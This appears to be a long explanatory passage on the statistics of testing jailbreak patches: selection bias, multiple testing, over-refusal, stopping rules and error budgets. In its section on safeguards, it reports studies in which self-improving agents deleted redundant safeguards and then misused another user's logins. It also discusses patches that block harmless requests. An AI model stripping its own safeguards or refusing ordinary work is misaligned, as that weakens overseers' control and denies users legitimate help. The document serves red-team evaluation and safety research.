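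### Keeping whatever scores better

Luck can also affect the choice when there is only one patch per round. Suppose a patch actually raises the attack success rate by 2.8 points, and the comparison with the old model has a standard error of 2.8 points. The patch will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and a team that keeps whichever model scores better will keep it. In those cases, the patch will appear to lower the rate by 1.5 points on average.

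Hu and Tang tested this keep-if-better rule over many rounds. In each round, a language model read its current instruction and four tasks it had got wrong, then wrote four new instructions. The loop scored all four on a small selection set, which stayed the same in every round, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' messages by purpose, and solving school mathematics problems. To measure how much the instructions had really improved, the researchers also scored them on 600 held-out items.

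The researchers' model of a single round splits the error in a candidate's measured gain into a part shared by all four candidates, because they face the same items and the same current instruction, and a part specific to each candidate. The predicted winner's curse closely matched the one they observed when they simulated the choice on held-out data. With 16 selection items, the winner's real lead over the average candidate in its round was only 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the AI model and task. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements.

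The researchers then wrote down five hypotheses and ran a fresh set of loops, with eight random starts for each of four combinations of model and task. When the selection set had 16 items, the loops' final scores on it were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. In the bank-message loops with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is well within the noise.

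A larger selection set also sometimes led to better instructions. On question sorting, going from 16 to 256 items raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On mathematics, the larger set made no detectable difference.

One might expect a stricter rule for accepting changes to help. Hu and Tang tried three:

- a paired significance test, which accepts a rewrite only if it wins by more than chance would easily explain
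- a rule that uses pilot data on how good rewrites usually are
- a rule that picks the winner on half of the selection items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half

None of these rules beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-data rule ended 2.1 points behind on average and the two-halves rule 1.6 points behind, though both differences could be due to chance. On question sorting, the significance test missed most of the available gain because it rejected many good rewrites along with the bad ones. The study had a good chance of detecting an average benefit of about 3 points from the pilot-data rule, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

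This may be because luck makes the simple rule stricter over time. An instruction accepted with a lucky score is harder to beat on the same items, so later candidates need a larger measured gain. With 16 items, the gains from changes accepted against an already selected instruction were overstated by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh items predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang consider this explanation consistent with their data but did not isolate the cause.

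Checking the result helped more than changing the rule. The researchers scored the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

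These loops improve prompts for ordinary tasks, with no attacker and a fixed rule for grading answers, so the percentages do not carry over to jailbreak patches. The statistical effect still applies, because it arises whenever candidates are kept for scoring better on a noisy measure. A late patching round probably resembles the loops that started from an already good instruction. When GEPA, a prompt optimiser, started from its own best program with 16 validation items, its scores implied gains of 25 points on both tasks tested, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

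### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest correction is to measure the winning patch again on attacks that weren't used to choose it. If attacks are scarce, the team can use half of them to choose the patch and report its rate on the other half.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method called SIREN. SIREN starts after the search has ended, with a fixed shortlist of candidates and test items that the search never used. It randomly splits the items in half ten times. Each time, it weights every candidate, giving more weight to those that score better on one half, and then scores the weighted mixture on the other half. The reported result is the average over the ten splits. Resampling adds an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the choice as well as in the scores.

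The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with eleven open models and two search methods. On average, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, and SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of that value. But the reference value was the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture of candidates. At the setting they used, a candidate that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may therefore be the winner's real advantage. A team releasing a single patch needs that patch's own rate, which it can estimate more directly by choosing the patch on one half of the data and measuring it on the other.

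One can also calculate how large an improvement chance alone would produce. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, did this for prompts meant to help a model on the group of cases where it does worst. They resampled the test items thousands of times, each time comparing all the prompts on the same resample. To simulate a world where no prompt is better than the original, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gains. They then recorded the largest remaining gain in each resample.

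On a test of detecting toxic online comments, the best of 36 prompts improved accuracy on the worst-scoring group by 1.9 points. Chance alone would give the best of 36 an average gain of 2.7 points, so the search found no detectable improvement. On a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best of 33 prompts gained 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 expected by chance, and noise produced a gain at least that large in only 1.4% of resamples.

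A patching team can run the same calculation on its existing results if it has kept the result for each attack. The calculation accounts for similarity between candidates because it uses the same resamples for every candidate. As with the earlier error bars, the team should resample similar attacks as a group.

### Testing many harm categories

A team that reports results by harm category also has many chances to see a false improvement, even with only one patch. Suppose it tests 20 categories and the patch has changed none of them. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

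The standard corrections use p-values. A category's p-value is the probability of measuring a drop at least as large as the observed one if the patch had no effect.

**Bonferroni's correction** divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 categories, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false improvement at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

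**Holm's procedure** gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer null hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

**False-discovery control** limits the average share of false findings among the reported improvements, here to 5%. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 20, then accepts the k categories with the smallest p-values. It requires tests that are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

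Suppose the five smallest p-values are those in the table and the other 15 are above 0.05:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | False-discovery control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | improved | improved | improved |
| 0.0026 | not shown | improved | improved |
| 0.0040 | not shown | not shown | improved |
| 0.0090 | not shown | not shown | improved |
| 0.0300 | not shown | not shown | not shown |

Holm's advantage over Bonferroni is often small in practice. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) applied both within 16 groups of 156 tests. Without correction, 1,798 results were significant, compared with 1,400 under Holm and 1,347 under Bonferroni. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) found that, on data with planted effects, false-discovery control detected more of the effects than Bonferroni did, but a much larger share of its findings were false.

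A correction for multiple testing can also remove a false positive. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) had seven significant results among 16 tests, and six survived Holm's procedure. The other was a negative control, where no effect should appear.

Holm's procedure suits a public claim that a patch fixed particular categories, because one false claim could mislead someone who relies on it. False-discovery control suits a team deciding which categories to study next, when a few wrong leads do little harm. If the team named one overall success rate as its main result before testing, that result needs no correction for multiple testing. None of these methods corrects the estimated size of an improvement. A category that passes a strict threshold has usually passed partly by luck, so the measured drop in its success rate is likely to be too large.

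Splitting the attacks into more categories also makes each test weaker. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success for some categories with only 6, 11 or 14 harmful behaviours. Marchenko and Somov measured the loss of precision by dividing the same sentence-comparison examples into random groups and looking at the worst group. They found significant gains for 17 of 22 optimised prompts when the whole test was one group, but for none when it was split into ten, although the predictions were the same.

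Reporting only the worst category can also hide a real gain. In a test on toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, which had started with the lowest accuracy, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so the worst-language score rose by only 2.4 points. A patching team that reports its worst category should also report the change in the category that was worst before the patch.

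### Damage from the patch

A patch that stops attacks can also block more harmless requests, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes a classifier that the company added after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

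Some of this over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless uses that its cybersecurity classifiers block as a precaution, and says it can adjust the margin's size. In August it loosened Fable 5's separate biology safeguards, which cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). After retraining the biology classifier, Anthropic checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content. This check was necessary because a classifier that never triggers would pass any test that used only harmless requests.

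Over-refusal matters even more when several patches have similar attack success rates. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a study of model rankings, found that the reported winner was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, and it recommends reporting a set of plausible winners. A patching team with such a set can choose among the patches by their side effects, such as over-refusal.

Side effects can differ greatly between patches. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tested four patching methods that change a model's internal activations while it runs. For each confirmed jailbreak, the tests used the original prompt, 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. Gemma 4B, a small open model, refused 87.6% of the harmful prompts with a patch called AdaSteer and 87.1% with one called AST. But it complied with 86.7% of the similar harmless prompts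 with AdaSteer and only 28.4% with AST.

General ability tests can miss over-refusal. A third method, CAST, lowered Llama 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points, but the share of harmless prompts resembling attacks that the model didn't refuse fell from 97.1% to 70.8%. A test for over-refusal therefore needs harmless prompts that look like the attacks.

Sometimes no candidate does well on both attack success and over-refusal. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) compared 16 defence set-ups for a model that reads images. For 12 of them, another set-up was at least as good on both measures and better on one. The remaining four had attack success rates between 43% and 89%, and none combined a low rate with low over-refusal. A team in this position has to decide how much over-refusal it will accept, which cannot be settled by a statistical test.

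The test for damage must also differ from a test for improvement. The team should set the largest rise in refusals of harmless prompts it will tolerate and require the whole 95% confidence interval for the change to lie below that limit. Suppose the old model refuses 25 of 500 harmless prompts and the patched model refuses 30 of another 500. The rise from 5% to 6% isn't statistically significant, but the interval runs from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 3.8. If the team can accept a rise of at most 2 points, this result doesn't show that the patch is acceptable.

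Applying Holm's procedure to tests that look for damage would make real damage harder to detect. The team can instead require a patch to show acceptably low damage in every category, and test each category at the 5% level without a correction. A patch that does too much damage in any category then has at most a 5% chance of passing, because it must pass that category's test. But a harmless patch has many chances to fail, so each category needs plenty of prompts.

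### Safeguards that cover for each other

A patch can also weaken other protections. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied language models as they repeatedly repaired code that configures computer systems. In 13.8% of 5,968 repair histories, the code later failed at least one security check it had previously passed. Leaving out ambiguous cases lowered the figure to 3.3%.

When several safeguards stop the same harm, an ordinary test may not detect that one has been removed. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied this problem in AI agents that improve by editing the written rules around a fixed model. In one environment, the agent's notes contained another user's login details, which the agent should not use. In the other, clean-up jobs tempted the agent to delete data still in use. Each environment had four written safeguards, and Liu and Long measured the harm under all 16 combinations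 of them. They then ran 411 improvement loops, most of which proposed deleting one safeguard per round and used an acceptance rule to decide whether to delete it.

In the login environment, either of two safeguards was enough to protect the agent, so deleting one of them changed almost nothing. But under keep-if-better, five of six loops ended with an unprotected agent, meaning one that caused harm in more than 5% of runs. The rule had accepted the deletions one at a time because of chance differences in task success. None of the six loops that used a paired significance test ended with an unprotected agent.

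The significance test failed when deleting a safeguard really did improve task success. In the clean-up environment with a tight limit on steps, the safeguards used up steps that the agent needed for its job. The test accepted 46 of the 92 deletions that had shown a clear benefit in earlier measurements, compared with 9 of the 292 others. A larger test made the problem worse. When one safeguard reduced task success by 15 points, all six agents stayed protected in loops that tested each change on 20 tasks, but none did in loops that used 40. The larger test could detect the benefit of deleting the safeguard more reliably, and the rule was based only on task success.

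Checking directly for harm helped, but it did not preserve the spare safeguards. One loop accepted three deletions while a harm check on each batch found no new harm. With its original model, the final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs. Under the same rules, it misused logins in 57.5% of runs with a weaker model that relied on different safeguards, and in at most 5% with two stronger models.

So and colleagues tested two remedies. The first stopped the loop from editing the safety text. The second accepted a change only if the agent stayed protected with each remaining safeguard removed in turn. In the login environment, the second remedy kept all six agents protected without reducing task success. In the clean-up environment with few steps, it kept them protected but lowered task success by 35 points. Most of the loops were designed to propose deletions, so the study shows how safeguards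 can disappear but doesn't estimate how often this happens in real systems.

These loops tried to raise task success, but a patching cycle could lose safeguards in a similar way. Suppose a new classifier blocks every known attack that an older instruction used to stop. Removing the instruction leaves the attack success rate unchanged and may reduce over-refusal, so a team that looks only at those two measures may remove it. An attacker who later gets past the classifier would face one safeguard fewer. To detect this kind of loss, the team can run its attacks with each safeguard switched off in turn, before and after the patch. With four safeguards, that takes four extra runs of the attack set for each version, so it makes sense only for patches the team is seriously considering for release.

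## Deciding when to stop patching

Teams often keep patching a model until its attack success rate drops below a threshold, then release it. But in every round, the measured rate could fall below the threshold by luck, and the team stops the first time it does.

### Ten tries at a threshold

Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 10% and none of the patches changes it. In each round, the team runs 100 fresh attacks and releases the model if five or fewer succeed. A single round has a 5.8% chance of passing by luck, according to the binomial distribution. The chance that at least one of ten rounds passes is 1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰, or 45%, and over 20 rounds it is 69%. A passing round shows an average rate of 4.4%, so the team would report less than half the true rate.

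The team can reduce this risk by running another 100 fresh attacks after a pass and releasing the model only if five or fewer of those succeed too. The chance of a false pass then falls to 0.33% per round and 3.3% over ten rounds. This adds little work, because the team runs the second test only after a pass. But good versions also fail more often. A model with a true rate of 3% passes one test 92% of the time and both tests 84% of the time. The second measured rate is also as biased as the first, since the team releases the model only when both are low. An unbiased figure has to come from attacks that play no part in the decision to release, which is why teams keep a sealed set.

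Even a pass on the first try is weak evidence that the true attack success rate is below 5%. With five successful attacks in 100, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is just over 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the team could allow at most one successful attack in 100. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% would have a 3.7% chance of passing this stricter test in one round, but a 31% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't remove the problem of repeated tries.

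A patching team has to decide when to stop at two levels. Within a round, it tests one fixed version and can stop early or run more attacks. Across rounds, it tests a new version each time. Statisticians worked out how to handle a fixed version decades ago, but their methods only partly apply when the version changes.

### Stopping early on one fixed version

Choosing when to stop based on the results so far is called optional stopping. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level assumes the team looks at the results once, and each extra look adds another chance of a false positive. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that stopping at the first significant difference raised the false-positive rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four.

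The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War to check factory output. To apply it to a model, the tester chooses two attack success rates, say an acceptable 2% and an unacceptable 10%, and tracks how much more probable the results are under 10% than under 2%. This ratio starts at 1. Each successful attack multiplies it by 0.10 / 0.02 = 5, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.98 ≈ 0.918. To keep the chances of wrongly failing and wrongly passing the model each near 5%, the tester fails it when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and passes it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

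If no attack succeeds, the model passes after 35 attempts. Each successful attack adds about 19 to the number of refusals needed to pass, and the model fails if two of the first five attempts succeed. For a model with a true attack success rate of 2%, this test takes about 55 attempts on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates takes 89.

Ending the test early saves attempts but makes the estimated failure rate less reliable. About half the time, a model with a true failure rate of 2% withstands the first 35 attempted attacks, so the test ends with a measured rate of zero. Passing is good evidence against a rate of 10%, but the team shouldn't report zero as the model's failure rate.

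Wald's test also has no maximum length. It runs longest when the true rate lies between the two named rates, and in this example a true rate of 5% makes the two verdicts about equally likely. If the attempts are independent, the test is certain to end, but nobody can predict when. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be why clinical trials have seldom used it.

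### Planning the looks in advance

Medical researchers more often use group-sequential tests, which fix the number of looks at the data in advance and apply a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would, so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two best-known versions, which both divide the measured difference by its standard error and compare the result with a threshold. Stuart Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method sets the threshold by dividing a constant by the square root of the share of the data collected so far, which makes it very strict early on and less strict later.

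With five evenly spaced looks, the methods require these two-sided p-values:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* also describes a simpler rule by Richard Peto, which requires a p-value below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. Pocock's limits suit a team that wants to reject bad versions quickly, while O'Brien-Fleming limits suit one that expects to run most of its attacks anyway, because the last look is almost as powerful as an ordinary test. In the A/B testing study, adding one early look with O'Brien-Fleming limits raised the maximum sample size from 500 to at most 519.

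To measure how much testing such methods can save, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM applied Pocock's method to the results of 206 models that read images and text (*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, 2026). Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost, and stopping at 1.5 points saved about half. Another rule, which stopped when more data barely improved precision, cut the cost by 44% and gave up 0.132 points of precision.

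The sequential method usually saved at least 60% of the work when two models differed by more than 2 points, but it typically needed the whole benchmark when they were less than 1.2 points apart. It distinguished 76% of 1,000 pairs, compared with only 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. In a simulated upgrade decision, where the new model had to be at least 2 points better, the method used 63% of the examples on average.

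Arviv and colleagues also list stopping rules that a patching team could use directly. The team can stop when the rate is clearly above or below its release threshold, when two versions are practically equivalent, or when further testing is unlikely to show a worthwhile gain. However, their benchmarks were ordinary ones with scores far from zero. The method also assumes independent examples and a roughly normal test statistic, and a red-team set with related prompts and few successes violates both assumptions.

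### Tests that allow any number of looks

With anytime-valid tests, testers don't have to plan in advance when they will check the results. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains these tests as a form of betting. The tester bets against the hypothesis that the model is bad, in a game where nobody can expect to profit if that hypothesis is true, so a large profit is evidence against it.

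Suppose a team wants to show that the attack success rate is below 5%. It starts with one unit of money. Each refusal multiplies the money by 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.042, and each successful attack multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the team breaks even on average. If the rate is higher, it loses money on average. The team passes the model once it reaches 20 units.

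Under Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* reaching 1/α units in such a game is at most α, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. This is because a player who quits on reaching 20 units still has at most one unit on average, which would be impossible if the player reached 20 more than one time in 20.

With no successful attacks, the model passes after 73 attempts, compared with 59 for a test whose size the team fixes in advance (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). Each successful attack means the model needs another 39 refusals to pass. In return for this extra work, the team can check after every attempt and stop or extend the test for any reason. The multipliers above suit a model with a true rate near 1%. Bets with these multipliers would usually lose money on a model at 4%, even though it meets the requirement, so the team would need smaller bets and many more attempts to pass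 it.

The threshold of 20 is stricter than necessary if the team caps the number of attempts. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower one. The team can still stop before the cap, but may lose the guarantee if it continues past the cap.

*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) states that Ville's inequality doesn't cover a change of experiment halfway through, and a patch is such a change. If a team carried its winnings from the old version to the new one, reaching 20 units would show only that at least one of the versions had a rate below 5%, and it might be the old one. The team therefore has to start again with one unit for each new version.

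### PACE and the guarantee for a single patch

*PACE*, by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), applies a betting test to each proposed change in a system that improves itself. It runs the old and new versions on the same items and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. On each remaining item, the test bets half its money that the new version did better. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The system adopts the change if the money reaches 20 times the starting amount, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the items run out first, it keeps the old version.

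If the new version is no better than the old one, it wins at most half of the deciding items on average, so by Ville's inequality the system wrongly adopts it at most 5% of the time. In a patching cycle, these items would be attacks that succeed against one version and fail against the other.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models that rewrote their own instructions, mostly for school mathematics. In one set of runs, the starting instructions contained a harmful line, and removing it gave a large real gain. PACE adopted that change and no others. Keep-if-better, which adopts any change that scores higher, also achieved the gain, but 30 to 42% of the changes it adopted brought no improvement on a larger check. When no real gain was available, keep-if-better adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE adopted fewer than one on average. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy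 under keep-if-better.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and Tang, whose stricter acceptance rules did no better than keep-if-better over whole runs. The results probably differ because ZayxShawn's runs contained one large improvement or none, while some of Hu and Tang's tasks offered many real gains that a strict rule rejected. In a PACE run with a smaller planted gain of about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained 18. When the gain was large, an ordinary paired test of fixed size did as well as PACE, so much of the benefit probably came simply from requiring a significant result. Each comparison used only three to five runs.

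The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately. If ten useless patches each have an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. ZayxShawn says that PACE doesn't control errors over a whole run, and argues that a correction was unnecessary in these experiments because it sometimes missed the real improvement.

The guarantee also requires a fair bet. The PACE runs reused the same 40 questions in every round, and ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question. Reuse is a more serious problem for patches, because a patch that only fits the known attacks can win nearly every bet on them.

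### Dividing an error budget across rounds

A team can set a limit on the chance of ever passing a bad version during a whole cycle and give each round a share of it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) develop this approach for systems that modify themselves in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. If round k has at most an αₖ chance of passing a bad version, then by the union bound the chance of ever passing one is at most the sum of the αₖ, even if the rounds aren't independent. Each test must still be valid given everything that happened before it, so the team must finish the patch before it draws the attacks for the test.

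If the team knows it will run at most K tests, it can use Bonferroni's correction and give each one δ/K, where δ is the total error budget. If it doesn't know, it can give test k δ / [k(k + 1)]. These shares are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds δ, however long the cycle continues.

The table shows a total budget of 5% and a requirement that the rate be below 5%. The number of attempts is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is no larger than the round's share, assuming that no attack succeeds:

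| Test | Equal share of ten | Attempts | Shrinking share | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 104 | 2.5% | 72 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 104 | 0.83% | 94 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 104 | 0.17% | 125 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 104 | 0.045% | 151 |
| 20 | none left | – | 0.012% | 177 |

Without a budget, each test would need 59 attempts, so the correction doubles or triples the number of attempts needed for a clean test, even for a long cycle. In the opening example, 100 attacks per round would be slightly too few for a budget split into equal shares, even if none of them succeeded.

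Comparisons between two versions lose more statistical power, especially when the improvement is small. Wu and colleagues simulated testing for a modest gain with at most 512 paired observations. At the 5% level, their test detected the gain 29% of the time. At the level left for the tenth test under the shrinking schedule, it detected the gain less than 5% of the time, and even the best possible test would have detected it only 15% of the time.

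They also compared whole runs with and without a budget in four simulated settings. With a budget, 0.15 to 0.20% of runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. Testing every change at the 5% level raised this to between 3.35 and 3.95%. But in all four settings, the runs with a budget cost more and ended with worse performance, and nearly all the mistaken changes they avoided would have had no effect.

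This suggests keeping the budget for release decisions. Adopting a useless patch halfway through a cycle does little harm, and the team can screen patches on development attacks as often as it likes without spending the budget. It spends a share only when it opens a test that could lead to release. That test counts against the budget whether or not the model passes, and Wu and colleagues warn that restarting the process must not reset the count. The team therefore has to record the schedule before it starts.

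Small losses can still add up. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied rules for approving successive versions of diagnostic software. One rule compared each version only with the last approved one and allowed it to be slightly worse on some measures. In a simulation, the software got steadily worse until its sensitivity and specificity were well below those of the original, a process known as bio-creep. Comparing each version with all earlier approved versions prevented this. A patching team that accepts up to 2 more points of over-refusal per round could end up 20 points worse after ten rounds, so it should also compare each version with the original.

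If a fixed error budget must cover an unlimited number of tests, the share left for each new test eventually shrinks to almost nothing. Feng, Emerson and Simon avoided this by limiting errors within a moving window of 15 time points, so a test's share becomes available again once the test leaves the window. This guarantee is weaker because bad approvals can still accumulate over several windows.

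All of this assumes that the attacks keep coming from the same population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for controlling errors over a sequence of tests need identically distributed data throughout. A new jailbreak published between two rounds violates that assumption. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines anytime-valid tests with a fixed error budget for AI agents that produce their own training data, but leaves open whether the guarantees hold in that setting. The study's live coding runs omitted the test for changes to the agent's software because it took too long. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a ceiling on how far such systems can improve, which depends on the costs of verification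 and evaluation. A statistical certificate no longer holds if the model's behaviour changes after testing.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian statistician would say most of this accounting is unnecessary. Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before the test, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed results at each rate. The result, called the posterior, describes how plausible each rate is after the test.

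If five attacks out of 100 succeed, the probability of those results at a true success rate p is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁹⁵. This is the same whether the team planned 100 attacks or stopped at 100 because it liked the results, so the posterior is also the same. It seems odd that a team's private plans should change what its data show about a model, and the Bayesian approach avoids this.

The approach also works for the threshold example. Suppose one version in five is good, with a true rate of 3%, and the rest are bad, with a rate of 10%. Good versions pass the test of 100 attacks 92% of the time, and bad ones pass 5.8% of the time. Among versions that pass, the share of good ones is 0.2 × 0.92 / (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.058), or 80%. A pass in round ten is as strong evidence as a pass in round one, so a team that knows how often its patches work doesn't need to correct for the number of rounds.

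Few teams know what fraction of their versions are good. If only one in 50 is, the same calculation gives a 25% chance that the passing version is good, but a team that assumed one in five would still report 80%. The nine failed rounds before the pass are also evidence that the team's patches rarely work, and the Bayesian argument does not justify ignoring them.

Choosing the best of several patches causes the same problem. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the winner's estimated rate stays close to its measured rate, so nearly all of the winner's curse remains. A prior fitted to the results of all the patches pulls the estimate back towards their average. A flat prior also doesn't protect against testing until the result looks good. If a model's true rate is exactly 5%, a team that can keep testing forever will eventually get a posterior that gives a 95% chance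 that the rate is below 5%.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian stopping tool that the UK AI Security Institute built for testing language models. The tool ends a test once the 97% credible interval, the range that has a 97% posterior probability of containing the true score, is narrower than a chosen width. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, stopping at a width of 5 points saved 57% to 97% of the trials. The scores after early stopping differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. For tests with yes-or-no results, the kind that produce an attack success rate, early stopping saved 59% to 84% of the trials.

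Early stopping did little damage to the scores, but the stated confidence was less reliable. In a simulation of yes-or-no results, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The study tested one fixed model at a time, so it doesn't measure the further error a team adds by selecting among versions.

Low rates need extra care because a run with no successes quickly produces a narrow interval. With a flat prior, the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide after 68 clean attempts. Pilditch's tool therefore multiplies the width by five whenever the estimated rate is below 1%, which raises the number of clean attempts needed to get below 5 points from 68 to 348. The method also assumes that the order of the attempts carries no information, which is true of a shuffled, fixed set of prompts but not of a red team that changes its attacks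 as it learns.

### What a clean result proves

If a model's true attack success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%, so 299 attempts without a success show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n attempts without a success is about 3/n.

The limit applies to a single attempt, so an attacker who can retry hundreds of times may still be likely to succeed. The judge in the earlier example misses one successful attack in ten, which raises the limit from 1% to 1.1%. It also wrongly flags 3% of safe answers, so even a perfectly safe model would almost never produce 299 clean results unless people checked the flagged answers.

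Related attacks weaken the result much more. With ten variants per template and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the 299 attempts count as about 54 independent ones, so the upper limit is roughly 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) warns that this shortcut is only approximate for clean results and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

To measure how far a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur also defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" within a given testing budget. A clean run multiplies the odds of elevated risk by [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ, where p₁ is the elevated rate and p₀ the acceptable one. Kaur usually sets p₀ to half of p₁, because safety reports often claim to have halved a rate.

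AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, shows how much the rate matters. If the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14. If it is 0.1% or 0.05%, the odds fall by only 23%. The required number of attempts grows in proportion as harm gets rarer:

| Elevated rate | Clean attempts to rule it out with 95% confidence | Clean attempts to shift the odds tenfold |
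|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

With a limit of 100,000 attempts, a clean result can't halve the odds of an elevated rate if that rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for harms that rare. The exact boundary depends on the two rates chosen. If "acceptable" meant a rate of zero, a clean AdvBench run would cut the odds of a 0.1% rate by 41% instead of 23%, which is still weak evidence.

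The strength of evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the two risk levels seem equally likely at first, the result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean attempts if the elevated rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

These figures assume independent trials, so the team has to decide what counts as one. If a red-teamer sends 100 prompts and adjusts each in response to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowledge of the first. Sampling several responses to the same prompt can also make the unit unclear. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 for each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response its graders judged more harmful than a standard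 refusal. This gives the rate per prompt but not per response.

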